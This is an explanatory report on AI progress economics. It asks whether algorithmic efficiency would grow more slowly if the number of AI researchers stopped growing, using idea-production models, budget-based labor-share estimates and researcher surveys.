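# Would AI progress slow if the number of human researchers stopped growing before AI could replace them?

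## What is being asked, and what drives AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly over the past decade because companies trained them with more computation and because researchers found better ways to use it. The number of people doing that research grew exponentially. That growth cannot continue forever, since only so many people can learn to do the work. If it stops, algorithms may improve more slowly, unless AI systems have taken over enough of the research by then.

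Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, describes this as a race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people.) Todd asks whether AI models can start contributing to algorithmic research before the field runs short of human researchers, and he expects the answer around 2028–2032. In his account, each discovery makes the next one harder, so a constant rate of progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. He also describes a second race, over whether revenue from AI models can pay for the next round of training before that round becomes unaffordable.

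Competition for funding determines how fast computing power grows, and competition for researchers determines how fast the workforce grows. If both stopped growing at once, it would be hard to tell which had slowed progress. This report therefore assumes that computing power keeps growing and only the workforce stops, and asks how much progress would slow and whether AI could do the work of the missing researchers in time.

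### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

"Compute" means computation, and its several uses are easily confused. *Training compute* (C) is the computation used to train a model, that is, to set its billions of internal parameters. *Experiment compute* (E) is the computation researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the final model. For example, a researcher with a new method for filtering training data might train a few small models with it and a few without, then compare them. But Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as observing that many changes help small models and fail on large ones. Larger models therefore tend to require larger experiments.

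Companies also need compute to run trained models, which is called inference. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates inference compute from the other two kinds because it determines how much research AI systems can do. A company with plenty of chips for training could still have too few to run AI researchers.

*Algorithmic progress* (the growth of A) is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. If a model matches last year's best score with a third of the training compute, the factor is 3x. Ho prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. The *research workforce* (L) is the people whose work produces these gains, so it should include those who improve the data. It excludes sales staff and most other employees at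 an AI company. Todd admits that the boundary is hard to draw.

*Effective compute* is training compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). In Todd's example, companies use 4x as much compute as the year before, and algorithms become 3x as efficient. Effective compute then grows 12x, so the new model performs as well as one trained with the previous year's methods on 12 times the previous year's compute.

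Yearly growth factors multiply, so it is easier to compare their contributions using continuous growth rates (g), which add. These are the natural logarithms of the yearly factors, so doubling every year is a rate of 0.69. In Todd's example, compute grows 4x a year (g = 1.39) and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x (g = 1.10), for a total rate of 2.48. Algorithms therefore account for about 44% of the growth in effective compute, and only that part depends directly on researchers. If algorithms stopped improving, effective compute would still grow 4x a year for as long as training compute did.

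### How fast each part is growing

Training compute is the easier of the two to track. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard with figures as of 5 November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, at 5x a year since 2020. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its figure for a wider set of models since 2010 is similar, at 4.4x a year.

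Companies achieved this growth by running more chips in parallel, buying better chips and training for longer. Longer training will probably stop helping soon. Training time has grown about 1.4x a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Runs much longer than that would no longer make economic sense. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly than training compute, at 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. Experiments share these chips with training and customer use, so experiment compute will probably grow at closer to 2.5x a year than 5x, unless companies change how they divide their chips.

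Estimates of algorithmic progress agree much less. Figures of 3x to 4x a year are common, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them (an LLM is a large language model). These three concern different quantities, so they don't independently confirm one another. Epoch AI estimated the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a guess. The third figure comes from the falling price of open models, corrected for cheaper hardware.

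Ho gathered the published estimates for pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Their error bars together ran from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His own best guess for all of training is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says it might change from day to day. The table shows how much the central values differ.

| Source | Yearly factor | What it covers |
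|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | Training, with data and model size held fixed |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x (range 1.5x–7.5x) | Four pooled estimates; the main one concerns inference |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x (95% interval 1.5x–64x) | Pretraining |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | 10x (80% interval 2x–50x) | All training, including better data |
| MIRI | 16x–60x | Catching up with capabilities that already exist |

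Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data fixed and so leaves out improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the gains. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracks the models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any before them. Such models can learn from the output of an existing larger model, a technique called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's compute budget. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability without producing a new one, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the frontier advances.

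The methods are fragile too. One approach is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this approach to check its statistical model, accepting lines based on as few as three models. The statistical model gives a gain of 6x a year, while the lines give about 10x, with individual results from 2x to 400x. Ho gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on about a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a gain of more than two hundred million times a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but rely on assumptions of their own. One of Ho's papers treats every company's methods as equally good at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth as much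 as nine times too fast.

Some measured algorithmic progress may come from using existing innovations with more compute rather than from inventing new ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure their contributions, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten. Much of the remainder seems to come from a few changes whose benefit grows with scale. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design at one level of compute and 26 times more efficient at thirty times that level. To the extent that measured algorithmic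 progress works this way, it would continue without more researchers as long as training compute kept growing. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier.

The choice of estimate changes how much growth could be lost if algorithmic progress slowed. With training compute growing 5x a year, algorithms account for about 23% of the growth in effective compute under Gundlach's estimate of 1.6x, and about 59% under Ho's estimate of 10x.

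### Four reasons a workforce might stop growing as before

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and has been doubling in size every year. If that continued, it would have 8,000 after three years. If growth slowed to 25% a year, it would have about 1,950. If growth stopped (the *workforce freeze*), it would still have 1,000. If the field shrank by 10% a year, it would have about 730. In all three cases it would have fewer researchers than if it had kept doubling, but even the shrinking field would continue to make discoveries.

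Companies might also stop hiring because AI systems do the work that new employees would have done. Headcount would then stay at 1,000, as in a freeze, but if the AI systems do the work of 7,000 more researchers, no research input is lost. Headcount alone therefore cannot show whether research is short of labor. Pay and vacancies may be better evidence, because a company that cannot find the researchers it wants will tend to leave posts open and raise its offers, while one that has replaced them has little reason to. Replacement and shortage can also occur together, for instance where a company needs fewer programmers but cannot find enough people to choose and design its experiments.

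AI can add to research labor in two ways. *Augmentation* makes people more productive, as when a researcher uses an AI system to write and debug the code for an experiment. The *uplift* is the factor by which their output rises. In *automation*, AI systems do tasks without people. As a first approximation, total research labor is the number of researchers times the uplift, plus whatever AI systems do on their own. Only the automated work could continue without any researchers.

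However, simply adding AI labor to human labor overstates how much automation can replace. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks AI can perform and tasks only humans can, and treats the two as complements, so a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. Extra AI labor on the automated tasks therefore only partly makes up for missing people on the rest.

Augmentation can also hide the effect of a workforce freeze. If a workforce that had doubled every year stops growing at 1,000 researchers, but their uplift then doubles every year, they do the work of 8,000 after three years, and algorithms improve as though hiring had never stopped. The uplift has to keep doubling to replace the lost workforce growth, because a constant eightfold uplift raises the level of research labor once and adds nothing to its growth afterwards.

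An AI company could already have stopped adding researchers without outsiders noticing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which worked largely as an assistant to human researchers, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if a company in that position had hired no researchers all year, its models could still have improved faster than before, and outsiders could not have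 detected the missing hires from benchmark scores.

A jump in the amount of code also doesn't show how large the uplift is, because coding takes up only part of a researcher's time. For this reason, METR (2026), in an earlier analysis, started from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors produced and derived a separate figure for research. Todd gives the example that if coding is half of someone's work and becomes ten times faster, their overall productivity only roughly doubles.

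### What an answer has to contain

The first quantity to estimate is how much growth in algorithmic efficiency, and therefore in effective compute, would slow if the research workforce stopped growing but compute did not. The second is how long after the freeze AI systems would start adding research labor fast enough to make up for the missing growth in people.

A large slowdown would matter little if AI systems could do the work of the missing researchers as soon as growth stopped. Even a modest slowdown could greatly reduce progress if it began ten years before AI could replace researchers, because the shortfall in effective compute compounds every year. A freeze before automation would also delay automation, because the AI systems that would replace researchers are a product of the research it slows.

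## Why would progress slow if the number of researchers stopped growing?

If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would at first continue at the same rate, because the field would still have the same people and chips. Any slowdown would come later, because each improvement takes more work to find than the one before. How far progress slowed would depend on what else kept growing.

In several models of economic growth from around 1990, productivity growth depended on the number of researchers. A constant number gave steady exponential growth, and a larger number gave permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of the industrialized economies contradicted this prediction. He altered the model so that long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. If the number of AI researchers stopped growing, algorithms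 would keep improving at today's rate under the older models, but progress would slow under Jones's.

### The model of idea production

Applied to AI, the model has two equations:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × I^λ

I = E^(1−s) × L^s

The first equation gives the speed, dA/dt, at which algorithmic efficiency (A) rises. It depends on research input (I), a constant (θ) and two exponents, β and λ. The second equation combines experiment compute (E) and the research workforce (L) into research input. Its exponent s is the *labor share*. If s is 0.5, doubling either the number of researchers or the experiment compute raises research input by about 41%.

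Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this form of the model in an appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their main model treats experiment compute as the only input. They consider it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and the assumption also simplifies their mathematics. If compute were in fact the only input, s would be zero and freezing the number of researchers would not slow progress.

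The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the first equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

g_A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

As algorithms improve, A^β rises, so the same research input produces a smaller percentage gain. Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 13% if β is 0.2, by 52% if β is 1.05 and by 88% if β is 3. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Earlier discoveries can still help later research. When β is between 0 and 1, they lead to larger absolute improvements, but these grow more slowly than A, so the percentage gains shrink.

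The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the speed by only 41%, because some of the added effort repeats what others are doing. For example, companies that keep their results secret may all run the same failed experiment. Duplication reduces what researchers achieve this year, whereas a high β makes work harder for later researchers.

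### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known example of progress requiring more and more researchers is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

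*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses this history to estimate β. Transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year while research effort rose by a factor of 18 over some four decades, or about 7% a year. If β had been zero and λ had been 1, the increase in effort would have made density grow 18 times as fast, so the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. Dividing 7% by 35% gives a β of about 0.2.

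That is the lowest value among the cases Jones reports. He gives about 3 for the US economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. We can't infer the value for AI algorithms from these figures, but a β of zero would make AI unlike every other field in the comparison.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the research by Bloom and colleagues, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first and, unsurprisingly, took more people. This is a fair objection to saying that progress has become "harder", since a chip researcher today adds far more transistors than a predecessor did. But it doesn't change how a freeze would affect AI, because the growth of effective compute depends on the percentage by which algorithms improve.

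AI algorithms seem to follow the same pattern. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), says algorithmic efficiency has improved at a steady exponential rate over the past decade. Researchers and compute multiplied over the same period. With β at zero and λ at 1, a tenfold rise in research input would have turned a gain of 3x a year into one of about 59,000x a year. Measurements of algorithmic progress are poor, but an acceleration that large would almost certainly have shown up in them.

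### Why steady progress needs growing input

The growth rate g_A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β stays constant only if I^λ and A^β grow equally fast. I^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research input, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Progress is therefore steady when

β × g_A = λ × g_I

Dividing both sides by β gives g_A = r × g_I, where r = λ/β is the *returns to research*. The growth rate of research input is the average of the growth rates of compute and labor, weighted by their shares. Putting that in gives the steady state:

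g_A = r × [(1−s) × g_E + s × g_L]

This formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, not the number itself. A field that expands from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 and then stops will have better algorithms than if it had stayed small, but in the long run it will not improve them faster. If r is 0.95, a value Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, algorithms can keep improving 3x a year only if research input grows about 3.2x a year.

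If the number of researchers stopped growing, their skill might grow instead, because their average experience would rise quickly. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6x a year. At that pace, nearly 40% of employees have been there for less than a year even if nobody leaves, and that share would fall fast if growth stopped.

Jones concludes that better researchers probably could not substitute for more researchers for long. Twenty years of education makes people more productive by a fixed amount, so the next generation with twenty years of education would be no more productive than the last. For skill to grow exponentially, people would have to learn at a rate proportional to the skill they already had. A child whose parents had twice the skills of another child's parents would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones sees essentially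 no evidence of that.

If experience made a workforce of fixed size 50% more productive over five years, that would add about 0.08 a year to the growth rate of research labor, compared with the 0.47 lost when a workforce stops growing 1.6x a year. The extra growth would end after five years. Temporary gains can still be important. Jones attributes more than 80% of the growth in US income per person since 1950 to changes that cannot continue forever, such as rising education and a growing share of people doing research.

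Companies hire the best candidates first, so a freeze might also slow progress less than headcount suggests. If a workforce doubles and the newcomers are half as productive as the existing staff, research labor rises by only 50%. But estimates of s and r based on headcounts already include this effect, because they relate past progress to everyone hired, including the weaker recruits. Discounting the missing hires further makes sense only if the quality of recruits is now falling faster than it did in the years the estimate covers.

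### Freezing labor alone, or labor and compute together

If the workforce stops growing but experiment compute keeps growing, g_L is zero and the steady-state growth rate becomes r × (1−s) × g_E. Progress remains exponential, but at a lower rate that depends on s and r.

If both inputs stop growing, no positive rate can last. Research input is constant, but every gain in efficiency makes the next one harder, so the growth rate keeps falling. In the equation for g_A, only A^β still changes. The growth rate therefore shrinks at a proportional rate of β × g_A, which means that dg_A/dt = −β × g_A². Starting from a growth rate of g0, the solution after t years is

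g_A = g0 ÷ (1 + β × g0 × t)

If g0 = 1.1 (about 3x a year) and β = 1.05, the denominator after two years is 1 + 1.05 × 1.1 × 2 = 3.31. The growth rate has then fallen from 1.1 to 0.33, or about 1.4x a year.

The table compares the two freezes, with β at 1.05 in both. For illustration, it assumes that freezing labor alone would eventually lower the growth rate from 1.1 to 0.83 (2.3x a year).

| Years after the freeze | Yearly gain, only labor frozen | Yearly gain, labor and compute frozen |
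|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| 1 | 2.5x | 1.7x |
| 2 | 2.4x | 1.4x |
| 5 | 2.3x | 1.2x |
| 10 | 2.3x | 1.1x |

Algorithms keep improving even when both inputs are held constant. With β close to 1, they improve by nearly the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage gain shrinks. Over five years they would become about 6 times more efficient, compared with 243 times if progress continued at 3x a year.

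The result for freezing labor alone depends on the second equation's assumption that more compute can always make up for part of the missing labor. But a fixed group of researchers might reach a point where they cannot design and interpret enough experiments to use more compute. Research input would then stop growing even if compute kept growing, and progress would decay as it does when both labor and compute are frozen.

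The equation seems to overstate what compute can do, especially when the workforce shrinks. In standard growth models, living standards stagnate as the population dwindles (Jones 2022, *The End of Economic Growth?*). In AI, growing compute could prevent this stagnation. With equal shares for labor and compute, and experiment compute growing 2.5x a year, the workforce would have to shrink by 60% a year before long-run progress stopped. It is hard to believe that a field could lose more than half its researchers every year and still improve its algorithms exponentially. The equation is therefore probably more reliable when the number of researchers stops growing than when it falls rapidly.

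Both calculations also leave out research by AI systems. Forethought considers a field where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Better algorithms then supply more research labor, so research input grows without more people or chips. Forethought thinks this feedback would probably outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas, though this requires a higher r than the 0.95 cited for OpenAI.

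### How quickly the slowdown would arrive

After a freeze of labor alone, the growth rate moves gradually from its old value to a new one, g_new. The same reasoning as before gives its path:

dg_A/dt = β × g_A × (g_new − g_A)

When g_A is close to g_new, the gap between them halves about every ln 2 ÷ (β × g_new) years. The size of the slowdown depends on r, but its speed also depends on β. An r of 0.95 is consistent with a β of 1.05 if researchers do not duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), or 0.53 if they duplicate a good deal of it (λ = 0.5). If g_new is 0.83, the gap halves about every 10 months with the higher β and every 19 months with the lower one.

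These figures are slightly too long for a field that starts well above its new rate, because ideas get harder faster while progress is still fast. Jones derives an exact formula for the time to cover half the distance:

t = ln[(g0 + g_new) ÷ g0] ÷ (β × g_new)

For a fall from 1.1 to 0.83, it gives about 8 months with the higher β and 15 months with the lower one.

Whole economies adjust far more slowly than AI. With β at 1, Jones calculates that productivity growth would take 41 years to complete half of its fall from 2% a year to 1%. The difference arises because further progress gets harder with each improvement, rather than with each passing year. At 1% growth a year, productivity takes more than a century to triple, while AI algorithms may improve threefold in one year.

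Whitfill and colleagues likewise put the half-life for AI at a matter of months while compute grows quickly, and they leave the transition out of their forecasts. The transition matters more for a workforce freeze, because much of the slowdown would never happen if AI systems replaced the missing researchers within a year. The slowdown would also start later than the formula implies, because the last people hired before the freeze would need time to become productive, and new algorithms reach users only after a company has trained a model with them.

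A new paradigm, such as a replacement for the transformer, might make research easy again. In the model, this raises θ. Suppose the growth rate has settled at 0.83 with a β of 1.05, and a new paradigm suddenly doubles the speed of research. Growth jumps to 1.66, but half of the increase disappears in less than six months as researchers use up the new easy gains. Algorithms end up nearly twice as efficient as they would have been, and then improve at the old rate.

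New paradigms would have to arrive more often than before to offset a freeze, because an estimate of r from a period that includes the invention of the transformer already reflects the past frequency of breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which would make new paradigms less likely to offset a freeze. The small-model experiments of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest instead that a few changes, including the transformer, account for much of the measured progress. If so, progress after a freeze could be much less smooth than the formulas imply.

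### How many researchers can work at once

In Jones's equation, adding enough researchers at the same time can make progress arbitrarily fast. Because some of their work is duplicated, each speedup takes a disproportionate increase in researchers, but there is no limit on speed. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times the research input makes progress ten times faster, and ten thousand times the input makes it a hundred times faster. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that unlimited speedups are implausible. He imagines a factory that makes robots. However many engineers joined it, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

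Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds *parallelization technology* to the model, meaning whatever allows people or AI systems to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Progress then depends on the scarcer of research input and parallelization technology. In AI research, some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or similar advances can shorten each one. Researchers also need to learn from one another's results and avoid pursuing the same ideas.

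Trammell thinks that in the past, a shortage of research input has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating researchers has. If that's the case, a hiring freeze would matter, and the standard model is a reasonable guide to its effects. But if AI companies already had more researchers than they could coordinate, extra hires would add little and a freeze would do little harm.

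Trammell's argument matters more for what happens after AI systems replace people, because their numbers could grow much faster than any human workforce. If parallelization technology keeps pace with those numbers, the standard model's predictions still hold. If it falls behind them but still advances faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate without causing progress to keep accelerating.

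AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But they also have the same biases. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

Researchers have barely studied how large these effects are. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, with a fixed time to work on it, and recording the group size at which adding agents stops helping. Without such measurements, the number of AI researchers a company can run is a poor guide to how many human researchers those AIs could replace.

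## How much of algorithmic progress depends on researchers rather than compute?

The effect of a workforce freeze depends heavily on the labor share (s), which nobody can observe directly. AI companies do not publish how much their researchers discovered with a given number of people and chips. But how the companies divide their spending between the two gives some evidence of how much each contributes.

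### What a research budget reveals

Suppose a company wants as much research as it can get from a fixed budget. It should move money towards whichever input yields more per extra dollar until the two yield the same. In the equation I = E^(1−s) × L^s, a 1% rise in labor raises research input by s percent, and a 1% rise in compute raises it by (1−s) percent. If the company spends W on salaries and K on experiment compute, the last dollar spent on each yields the same when

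s ÷ W = (1−s) ÷ K

This gives s = W ÷ (W + K), so the labor share is the fraction of the research budget spent on salaries.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this reasoning to OpenAI in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, on which Whitfill and colleagues rely. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Salaries were 41% of the total, so s would be 0.41. If OpenAI had moved $10 million from compute to salaries, labor would have risen by 1.4% and compute would have fallen by 1%. With s at 0.41, the resulting gain and loss in research input would each have been about 0.6%, so the company could not have improved on its choice. If s were 0.6, the same move would have raised research input by nearly 0.5%, and OpenAI should have hired more people and rented fewer chips.

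The raw figures include staff who do no research, which overstates labor's share, and leave out employees' equity, which understates it. Ho and Whitfill corrected for both, counted a broader set of research costs, and got a labor share of about 25%. Their central estimate is 0.33 for labor and 0.67 for compute, which lies between that result and the one from the raw figures.

The method also assumes that OpenAI could buy as much of either input as it wanted at the going price. If it could not get enough chips, an extra dollar of compute would have been worth more than an extra dollar of salaries, and the budget understates compute's contribution. If talent was scarce, the budget understates researchers' contribution. When a company has to raise its current researchers' pay to hire another top researcher, it stops hiring while one more would still be worth more than their salary. Both shortages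 are plausible for 2024, and it is hard to say which was worse.

### Estimating the returns to research

With a value for s, the steady-state formula from the previous section gives the returns to research:

r = g_A ÷ [(1−s) × g_E + s × g_L]

Ho and Whitfill used growth rates for the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The rates were 1.3 for compute (3.7x a year, based on OpenAI's yearly compute spending), 0.85 for staff (2.3x a year) and 1.1 for algorithms (3x a year). The denominator is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r comes to 0.955, which they round to 0.95. In the long run, doubling research input slightly less than doubles algorithmic efficiency.

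This estimate is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Since r is proportional to g_A, any disagreement about how fast algorithms improve applies to r too. Gundlach's figure of 1.6x a year would give an r of 0.4, and Ho's later best guess of 10x a year would give 2.0. The figure for compute may also be too low. If 1.3 is the growth of spending rather than of computation, then compute grew faster than that, because a dollar buys more computation each year, and r is lower.

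Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by the number of published papers. With this measure, their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All three estimates were very uncertain, although the whole 90% interval for language models lay above 1. Paper counts cover researchers at many institutions, but they cannot separate labor from compute, and they give a paper that nobody uses the same weight as the one that introduced the transformer.

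### Which input has the two-thirds share?

The two texts are inconsistent about what the 0.67 refers to. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues write research input as E^(1−α) × L^α, so that α is the labor share, and credit Ho and Whitfill with an α of about 0.67. But Ho and Whitfill assign 0.67 to experiment compute, and they derive it from compute's share of spending.

The arithmetic supports the original. The growth rates give an r of 0.955 if the 0.67 share is on compute, and 1.10 if it is on labor. The appendix puts 0.67 on labor but still reports an r of 0.95, so the two shares seem to be swapped there, even though Whitfill is an author of both texts. An r of 0.95 corresponds to a labor share of 0.33.

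The swap makes little difference to the appendix's own argument, which is about a slowdown in compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate there that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of AI time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) by about 45%. If compute grows at 1.3, the formula gives 43% with the shares as printed and 47% with them reversed. The swap matters far more for a workforce freeze, because the estimated loss of algorithmic growth is more than twice as large with the shares as printed as with them reversed.

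### Can more compute make up for missing researchers?

A fixed labor share implies that compute and labor can always replace each other to the same degree. Economists often use a more flexible formula:

I = [γ × E^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1) ÷ σ

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how far companies shift towards one input when the other becomes more expensive. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises by σ percent. The formula with a fixed labor share is the special case where σ is 1.

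When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes. If compute keeps growing while the workforce stays constant, compute eventually accounts for nearly all of the research input, and the freeze hardly affects long-run progress. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research input approaches a ceiling set by the number of researchers, however much compute a company adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 to examine how compute per employee changed with wages and compute prices. The first version of their model gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. The second gives −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which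 would make the inputs perfect complements.

The two versions measure compute differently. The first counts computation, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Buyers do that when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one. The second counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If the price of computation falls 30% in a year but the largest training run grows fivefold, an experiment on that scale costs 3.5 times as much. By this measure, compute became more expensive relative to wages, and the companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests that they could not do without large experiments.

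Noise in the data cannot explain the gap between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in their inputs and found standard errors of 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, which puts the first σ roughly between 1.3 and 3.9 and the second below about 0.7. Whether researchers and compute are substitutes therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Paino's observation that many changes help small models but fail on large ones favors the second version, which assumes that they do. Whitfill and Wu also give a statistical argument for the second version, which is that controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the result if the first were right.

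But the second version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Once the regression controls for training compute, headcount is therefore almost the only thing left that varies. The assumption also holds the number of large experiments constant for a decade, which they warn could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio for 2024 is itself in doubt. In one robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, which would make experiment compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it. An error in the ratio would not bias σ if it stayed the same every year, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

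Taken literally, the second version also conflicts with the history of AI. If the number of large experiments never changed and researchers could not substitute for them, research input hardly grew from 2014 to 2024. Algorithms would then have improved exponentially with almost no growth in input, which is impossible in the model unless ideas do not get harder to find. The companies probably ran more experiments over time or learned more from small ones. It is more plausible that experiments must grow in step with models, in which case growing compute adds less to research input than the budget suggests, and more of the past growth came from hiring.

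In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers an intermediate case, with ρ at −0.2 (a σ of 0.83), and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up algorithmic progress about 30-fold. Because the formula is symmetrical, unlimited compute with a fixed workforce would likewise raise research input by at most a factor of 32 if the two inputs start with equal weight. The labor share would rise long before that limit, from 50% at the outset to 61% after a tenfold increase in compute. Under mild complementarity, a freeze in the number of researchers would therefore do little harm at first and more each year.

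### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each one to imagine that the company had 900 times the research labor, in the form of 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing as usual. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run.

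These guesses imply a rough labor share. In the model, multiplying labor by 900 speeds up progress by a factor of 900^(s×λ), so a twofold speedup implies that s × λ is 0.10, and a twentyfold speedup implies 0.44. If researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), these are estimates of s itself. The budget-based value of 0.33 would then predict a speedup of about 9, which lies between the two. This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the researchers were judging progress over years or decades, as ideas became harder to find, and Forethought's sample was small and selective, with five people reached through professional contacts. If compute and labor are complements, the answers also understate labor's importance today, because the 900th copy of a researcher adds much less than the second.

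The interviews also suggest that no single labor share fits all AI research. One researcher described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, which would mean chips are scarcer than people. But small experiments are often limited by the time needed to write code, and another researcher thought that fine-tuning, or adapting a trained model to a particular use, depends more on talent than on compute. If so, a freeze on researcher numbers would slow small experiments and fine-tuning more than large tests of new designs.

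It would be just as useful to ask the reverse question of how much slower researchers would work with a tenth of the compute. If the answer were 2.5 times slower and λ were 1, compute's share would be log₁₀(2.5), or about 0.4, leaving 0.6 for labor. If λ were 0.5, the same answer would put compute's share at 0.8 and labor's at 0.2. Expert guesses about speed therefore cannot separate the labor share from duplication (λ). The budget method avoids this problem because it does not depend on λ.

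*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), a much larger survey conducted in the fall of 2023, asked AI researchers how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that halving researcher effort would have slowed progress less than halving most of the other inputs, and that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed it the most. But they judged that every input had contributed substantially.

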